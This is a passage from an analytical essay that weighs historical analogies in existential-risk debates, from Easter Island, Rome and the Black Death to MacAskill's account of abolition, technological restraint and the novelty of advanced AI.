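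Diamond called Easter Island "Earth writ small" and used it to warn that a global society might collapse, but an island that lost its trees and kept its people is not an example of such a collapse. His explanation of how people fail to notice slow damage could still be right, but he was guessing at what chiefs and carvers would have said. Discover's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* accepts that Diamond's larger message may have merit, but no longer treats the island's history as evidence for it.

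Frank's model doesn't depend on Easter Island in the same way, because its results follow from its equations and inputs. But without the island, the model has one fewer real example of the crash it describes, so there is less reason to think the inputs are realistic. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) still uses the island in a similar way, to illustrate a pattern of population change, while accepting that the old explanation should be revised.

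Some scientists now use Rapa Nui to reassure people. Gizmodo's *Genome Sequencing Provides Latest Evidence Against Easter Island's Societal Collapse* quotes a commentary on the genome study suggesting that the island could be "a hopeful story" about people learning to manage resources as their environment changes. This repeats Diamond's mistake of treating one island as a model of the planet. The Rapanui could replace some of what they lost by building rock gardens, but that doesn't show that we could replace a stable climate.

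Calling a society resilient can also hide how many of its people died. Savage Minds' *questioning collapse* (2010) describes a book whose contributors prefer "resilience" to "collapse" because peoples such as the Maya and the Easter Islanders are still around. Diamond replied that it made no sense to call a society resilient if everyone in it ended up dead. He was wrong about when and why most of the islanders died, but his point applies to the 1860s, when the islanders lost nearly everyone, even though they have descendants today.

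### Recovery after Rome and the Black Death

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill draw a more hopeful lesson from history. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century without ending European civilisation. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also discusses the fall of the western Roman Empire and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which regained its earlier population within about a decade. He thinks civilisation would very probably recover even if a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of people. If he is right, most conceivable collapses would be global catastrophes rather than existential ones.

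Rome is weak evidence that a global civilisation could recover from collapse, because western Europe did not recover alone. The eastern half of the empire lasted until 1453. Byzantine and Arab scholars preserved and extended Greek science, which western Europeans later translated, and paper reached Europe from China through the Islamic world. Recovery was also slow. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants in the second century, shrank to a few tens of thousands, and did not reach a million again until the 1930s. Hiroshima had even more help, since the rest of Japan could send food, engineers and trains.

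The Black Death is a better test, because it struck Europe, the Middle East and North Africa within a few years and left nobody nearby to help. But it killed people without damaging fields, tools or buildings, so the survivors had more land each, and in England their wages rose. A nuclear war that filled the upper atmosphere with soot could ruin harvests for years and leave survivors with less food each. Most medieval Europeans also lived on the land and knew how to farm it, unlike most people in rich countries today.

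Neighbours can also prevent a recovery. In the Americas, the survivors of the epidemics had to rebuild under foreign rule, and on Easter Island outsiders caused the disaster. A worldwide collapse would leave no neighbours rich enough to help or strong enough to invade, so we can infer little about its aftermath from the rate at which local societies recovered.

The origins of farming and states are better evidence about whether survivors could rebuild. Both began independently in several regions, including the Americas, which had no contact with the states of Europe and Asia. If 99 per cent of people died today, about 80 million would remain, roughly twenty times the estimated world population when farming began. They would already have domesticated crops, scrap metal and books. They might be scattered, hungry and at war, but some of them would probably farm successfully if the climate allowed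 it.

Industry, however, began independently only once, and MacAskill himself worries that survivors may struggle to industrialise again if we burn most of the easily reached coal. The chance that somebody succeeds depends on whether the obstacles are local. Suppose survivors live in ten separate regions, each with a 20 per cent chance of rebuilding an industrial economy. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one region succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89 per cent, and the others could learn from it. If a shared lack of fuel means that all ten succeed or fail together, the probability is only 20 per cent.

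### Kemp on who gains from a collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge and has criticised the field's methods, argues that people were often better off after the state that had taxed and conscripted them collapsed. Part of his evidence is that people in Europe grew taller after Rome fell. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys more than 400 societies over five thousand years. He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because a few people in them dominate the rest by force and by controlling resources such as stored grain. As the rulers take more, he argues, the society becomes more unequal and more fragile, until a drought, a war or a disease brings it down.

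Kemp is right that the fall of a state does not mean the end of the people it taxed, which is one reason lists of fallen states are a poor guide to extinction. His claim about health is harder to establish. The problems with judging early farmers' health from their skeletons apply here too, including the effect of migrants' genes on height. Survivors of an epidemic would also have had more land each, whether or not the state had fallen. To attribute better health to the collapse, we would need to compare the survivors with people who suffered similar losses under a state that survived.

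He nevertheless expects a modern collapse to be much worse. Subjects of ancient empires could usually keep farming or move away when their government disappeared, but most people today depend on supply chains, power grids and the work of strangers. Rulers fighting to keep control now have nuclear weapons instead of swords. States are so closely connected that the failure of one could spread around the world, and the climate is changing faster and over a larger area than it did in most past collapses.

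Kemp's pessimism rests on these differences between the past and the present, so it doesn't depend on whether the fall of Rome was good for peasants. The differences also weaken the reassurance that Ord and MacAskill take from history. If people survived the fall of earlier states because they could feed themselves, their survival gives little reason to expect that people who can't would survive. Modern societies have advantages too, including knowledge of how diseases spread and trade that can bring food to a region whose harvest has failed. Trade would help much less if harvests failed everywhere at once, or if nobody could run the ships. Researchers can study how much food people could grow and distribute without imported fuel and fertiliser, and we would learn more from that about surviving a modern collapse than from the history of Rome.

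## General objections to arguing from history, and the replies

Some critics would object to any exercise like Kemp's survey of fallen states, however good the evidence about each society. One objection is that treating the past as data leaves out the people who acted and hides disputes about why things happened. Another is that researchers notice only the history that fits their assumptions. A third is that advanced AI is too new for any precedent to apply.

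### MacAskill on the abolition of slavery

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* argues for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Part of his case is that a society's values are still fairly easy to change today, but advanced AI could make the values of a particular time or group permanent, which he calls value lock-in. His main historical example is the British campaign against slavery.

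1. Abolition was contingent, meaning that slavery could have lasted much longer if people had acted differently.
2. Moral progress is therefore not automatic, and a modern society could have terrible values.
3. Advanced AI might make permanent whatever values prevail when it arrives.
4. People who improve those values beforehand could therefore affect the whole future.

The historian Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as a fact that could not be changed. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against it, and within a few years people were boycotting sugar and flooding Parliament with petitions. Parliament ended the British slave trade in 1807 and voted to abolish slavery in the colonies in 1833.

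MacAskill asks why abolition happened in Britain and not in earlier slave societies. Enslaved people had resisted throughout history, so he looks for a new cause and finds part of the answer in a small number of Quaker activists. His favourite is Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados and set out to shame the Quakers who owned slaves. At a meeting in 1738, Lay ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the people near him with what looked like blood.

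His main authority is Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) is a leading study of how the British abolition movement began. Brown calls the movement's origins "deeply contingent". He argues that the American Revolution, with its talk of slavery and freedom, gave opposition to slavery a political importance it had lacked. After losing the American colonies, Britons were unusually willing to reform their empire, and several groups found that abolition served their own purposes, such as the Evangelicals' aim of making piety fashionable.

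Wyman-McCarthy, a specialist in this history, says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. So MacAskill's central historical claim is mainstream. But Brown emphasises an unusual political moment, while MacAskill emphasises activists' choices.

### Revolt, war and money

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. He points out that MacAskill discusses Lay at length but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution. Schliesser acknowledges that some of the endnotes are more nuanced.

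The missing events were large. Enslaved people in Haiti began to free themselves by force in 1791. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for abolition. The British government then paid slaveowners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its yearly spending, and nothing to the people who had been enslaved. In the United States it took a civil war to free about four million people.

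MacAskill replies that a full account of abolition would need its own book and would cover countless acts of resistance, and he names enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery. He concentrates on the activists because he is asking what was different about Britain. He quotes Brown's line that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious".

This is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but a familiar cause can still be necessary. Resistance also varied. Haiti's revolution succeeded where nearly all earlier revolts had failed, and the Jamaican rebellion may help explain why Parliament acted in 1833 rather than ten years earlier.

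Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, a long critical review, focuses on economics. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. The reviewers say that MacAskill reduces this to a crude theory of economic inevitability and then dismisses it. They also accuse him of citing the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn says his own findings are consistent with a strong version of "the Williams thesis".

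The charge about Blackburn looks weaker than it sounds, because historians use "the Williams thesis" for two of Williams's claims, that falling profits ended slavery and that profits from slavery helped to pay for Britain's industrialisation. Blackburn's *The Making of New World Slavery* is about how the system grew, so the words that Logos quotes are probably about the second claim. One can accept that claim and still deny the first.

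The reviewers have a stronger case about Lay. MacAskill takes his story from a biography by Marcus Rediker, who presents Lay's hatred of slavery as part of a wider rejection of the marketplace and its values. MacAskill leaves this out and calls Lay a "moral entrepreneur", which is a strange label for someone who rejected the marketplace.

### Does the conclusion need the simpler story?

To see what these omissions do to MacAskill's argument, we can put each rival account in place of his.

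| Main reason slavery ended | Could it have lasted much longer? | Lesson for people who want to change values |
|---|---|---|
| Activists' choices (MacAskill) | Yes | Speak up early and put up with ridicule |
| A rare political moment (Brown) | Yes | Be ready when such a moment comes |
| Revolt, war and compensation (Schliesser) | Yes | Gain power, or pay off those who stand to lose |
| Economic change (Williams) | Probably not | Change what is profitable |

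Including revolt and war in the history doesn't make abolition look more inevitable, because either side can win a war. Yellow fever badly weakened the army that France sent to retake Haiti in 1802, and the North could have lost the American Civil War. Only the economic account threatens the claim that abolition was contingent, and research has weakened half of it. According to Wyman-McCarthy, work in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy stayed lucrative well into the nineteenth century. The part about free-market ideas has held up better.

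The worry about lock-in holds even if Williams was right. If slavery was otherwise bound to end by 1900, someone in 1700 who could make the values of that year permanent would still have kept it going. Whether abolition was contingent matters more to MacAskill's other claim, that activists can make a lasting difference.

His claim requires a strong kind of contingency. Brown's evidence is about why the movement arose when it did, and an event whose timing is contingent can still be likely to happen eventually. Suppose each decade brought a one in ten chance of a moment like the 1780s. Slavery would then have had a 35 per cent chance of lasting another century without such a moment (0.9<sup>10</sup>), but only a 4 per cent chance of lasting three. A century's delay would have been a horror for millions of people, but it would not have changed the values of the distant future unless lock-in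 came before abolition.

Reich and Manuali add in *The Long, Long, Long Run* that contingency alone doesn't show that people can steer history, since an outcome that depends on luck is also contingent. Brown's account strengthens this objection, because no abolitionist planned Britain's defeat in America. But the London campaigners set out to end the slave trade and succeeded in twenty years, which suggests that people can sometimes steer events over a few decades. Abolition is not evidence that anyone can do so over thousands of years. Nor is it evidence that a change in values lasts by itself, since Germany put millions of foreigners to forced labour during the Second World War.

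MacAskill can omit much of the history and still show that abolition was not inevitable, but the omissions do more harm when he gives advice. He presents Lay as a model for people who want to change the world today. A reader who knew only Lay's story would learn to endure mockery without learning that Parliament paid slaveowners compensation. Wyman-McCarthy suggests that MacAskill could learn more about tactics from recent research on how a diverse coalition of Black and white activists won support.

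### Technologies that people gave up

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the study of existential risk builds contested assumptions into its methods. One is technological determinism, the idea that inventions arrive whatever people decide. Bostrom, for instance, has conjectured that if technological development doesn't stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Other researchers hold a subtler version, in which military and economic competition makes the arrival of any powerful technology almost certain. Cremer and Kemp say that, under either version, researchers tend to dismiss bans and moratoriums and prefer "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

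Someone who assumes that technology can't be stopped will look to history for how societies coped with new inventions, and may never look for inventions that societies gave up. Cremer and Kemp give cloud seeding as an example. The United States used it during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods, and Cremer and Kemp say the treaty seems to have curtailed further research.

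The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says most were abandoned. The United States also gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas thinks we underestimate how often this happens because people remember new weapons better than cancelled ones. When people do hear of a cancelled project, they often assume it would never have worked.

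Some technologies may have been abandoned because they were not useful enough. Nobody has clearly shown that cloud seeding did much for the American war effort, and armies give up useless weapons without a treaty. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the poor range of their batteries is a simpler explanation. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, a story that historians of Japan have largely rejected. The shoguns restricted guns but never abolished them, and farmers kept using them to scare animals off their crops. Maas has said that many of the roughly 160 candidate cases on his full list need much more investigation.

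Even with 160 sound cases, we could not calculate how often restraint succeeds without knowing how many comparable technologies people went on to build. The rate would be a half if they had built 160, but about 1 per cent if they had built 16,000. The list is more useful as proof that restraint sometimes happens, which refutes the claim that states always build any weapon they think might help them.

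It doesn't refute Bostrom, who was writing about the long run. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, distinguishes between technologies and basic regularities in nature. Inventors explore only some of the possible technologies, and one that gets an early lead, often by chance, tends to keep it. But there may be only a few basic regularities to find, and many routes to them. On this view, somebody was always likely to discover nuclear fission, while the number of states that built bombs depended on politics.

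Partial restraint is less reassuring when fewer builders are needed to create the danger. Most states that considered nuclear weapons don't have them, which surely makes nuclear war less likely, but nine states do. If a single developer could build an AI that endangered everyone, restraint by most developers would not be enough.

### Narrow methods and the replies

Cremer and Kemp also object that researchers usually start from a list of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone. People who study disasters also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and whether the response could make things worse.

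The lesson a researcher draws from the Irish potato famine depends on whether they look at hazards or vulnerability. The same blight ruined crops in Belgium and the Netherlands, but far fewer people died there, in the tens of thousands. A researcher who only counts hazards would record one plant disease and miss that most of the difference in deaths came from how people lived and were governed.

*Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (Kessler 2024) argues that longtermism makes the past "a minor and inconsequential foundation for action". That seems wrong about MacAskill, who spends a chapter on abolition, but he does use the past mainly as evidence about the future. Someone who thinks Britain still owes a debt to the descendants of the people it enslaved has a different reason to study the same events, and better forecasting would not repay that debt.

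The published replies to *Democratising Risk* are mostly about how it argues. Cremer (2021) announced an early version in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. A commenter, Rubi, complained that the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued and ignored the obvious case for differential development. The authors replied that they had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and that nobody else in the field had to answer every possible counterargument. Rubi answered that they could at least have dealt with the most obvious ones.

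Rubi has a point about the history. Cremer and Kemp say that early factory owners chose steam over more efficient water mills because steam let them build in towns full of desperate workers. Some scholars argue this, but others give more weight to cheap coal and a shortage of good river sites. If steam was also the cheaper choice in many places, the example is poor evidence against the idea that competition decides which technologies win.

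Another exchange was about industry itself. Cremer and Kemp wrote that for people who value virtue, freedom or equality, it is unclear why a future without industrialisation would be abhorrent. A commenter replied that such a future would mean losing nearly half of all children, as societies did before modern medicine. Someone else answered that whether this is tolerable depends on one's moral code. That is true, but few people hold a moral code under which these deaths wouldn't matter, and the paper would have been stronger if it had explained how a society without industry could keep children alive.

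Cremer also reported that senior researchers had tried to stop publication of her paper with Kemp because they feared offending funders, though she did not know if the fear was justified. MacAskill, who had only skimmed the paper, replied that he was keen to fund in-depth criticism, and several funders said they would not hold the paper against its authors. Cremer and Kemp note in their 2021 version that Open Philanthropy had given more than $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Garfinkel worked at that institute when he published his criticism of the argument from accelerating growth, in the same year that Open Philanthropy published Roodman's model. So funding did not prevent serious criticism in that case, but nobody can know how many papers went unwritten because researchers were worried about funders.

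### Is advanced AI too new?

In *On Historical Thinking; Thinking about Technology*, the historian Sowards describes and then questions the common view that the past offers few clues to a future so unlike it. The view has some force for AI, because no earlier invention could write software or help design its own successor.

Taken strictly, the objection that nothing in the past resembles AI rules out reassuring precedents as well as alarming ones. Failed predictions about earlier machines would be as irrelevant as the fall of the Aztecs, and Roodman's outside view would have no cases to draw on.

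Officials will use analogies whatever philosophers advise, as they did in 1965 with Munich and Korea. Writing an analogy down at least lets other people examine it. This is a good reason to study analogies carefully, but not to believe any of them. Writing down a bad analogy may also help it spread.

Novelty defeats an analogy when the new case lacks the cause of the past outcome. For example, the American programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft ran for about fifteen years and cost about a billion dollars, but no plane ever flew on nuclear power. Nobody could sell a partly developed nuclear plane, so once the government lost interest there was no reason to continue. AI companies, however, can sell each model on the way to a more powerful one. Maas accepts this point. He lists long development without profitable products along the way, control by a single institution and public aversion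 as features that helped past restraint, and says they seem absent or weaker for AI.

Some differences between a historical case and the present don't weaken the analogy. Before 1914, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, largely because each feared falling behind. Although AI is very unlike a battleship, two governments can have the same fear about it, so the precedent still supports a warning about races.

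The leading naval powers' later limits on battleships are a less certain guide. Their 1922 treaty worked for a time partly because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Data centres are also large and easy to see, but outsiders can't easily tell what the computers inside are doing. Whether the treaty is a useful precedent for AI therefore depends on the technical question of whether inspectors can find a way to check.

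Often nobody knows what caused a past outcome. Historians still disagree, for example, about how much free-market ideas contributed to abolition. We therefore can't say whether the same cause exists today, and the precedent can only suggest a possibility to investigate.

### What both sides owe the reader

Historians of technology have entered the debate about AI mainly to dispute determinism. One example is Vinsel's 2026 conference talk on how ordinary the adoption of AI looks. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* asks why some warnings about technology lead to action while others don't. It discusses an October 2025 video by the American senator Bernie Sanders, "AI could wipe out the working class". The video's title makes AI the cause, although employers would decide whether to replace workers.

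This is a useful correction, but showing that people made choices doesn't show that they could easily have chosen differently. Technology's Stories' *counterfactual history and the history of technology* distinguishes two reasons for asking what might have happened instead: to find out what caused an event, and to criticise the present by showing that it was not the only possibility. Maas's list mixes the two. A cancelled Soviet network may remind us that the internet could have developed differently, but to count it as evidence that restraint works, we need to know why officials cancelled it.

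Anyone who argues from history should cite specialists and check that they are answering the same question. MacAskill is right to rely on Brown, though Brown explains how a movement began rather than how slavery ended. Logos also cites a specialist, but probably on the wrong half of Williams's theory. Writers should also state the best rival account where readers will see it, as MacAskill could have done by moving some of his endnotes into the chapter.

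It also helps to state what each historical case is meant to show. Maas's argument would be easier to judge if he separated the examples that prove restraint is possible from those he would use to estimate how often it occurs. Kokotajlo set a higher standard with his published predictions about the conquistadors.

Critics of existential risk studies need contrary cases as much as researchers in the field do. Cremer and Kemp warn that fear of extinction could become an excuse for emergency powers that governments never give back. They cite the fall of the Roman and Weimar Republics and the surveillance that followed the attacks of September 2001. These cases show that the danger is real, but Britain postponed general elections during the Second World War and then held one in July 1945, before the war with Japan had ended. Anyone estimating how often emergency powers outlast the emergency would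 also have to count the powers that lapsed on time, which few people remember.
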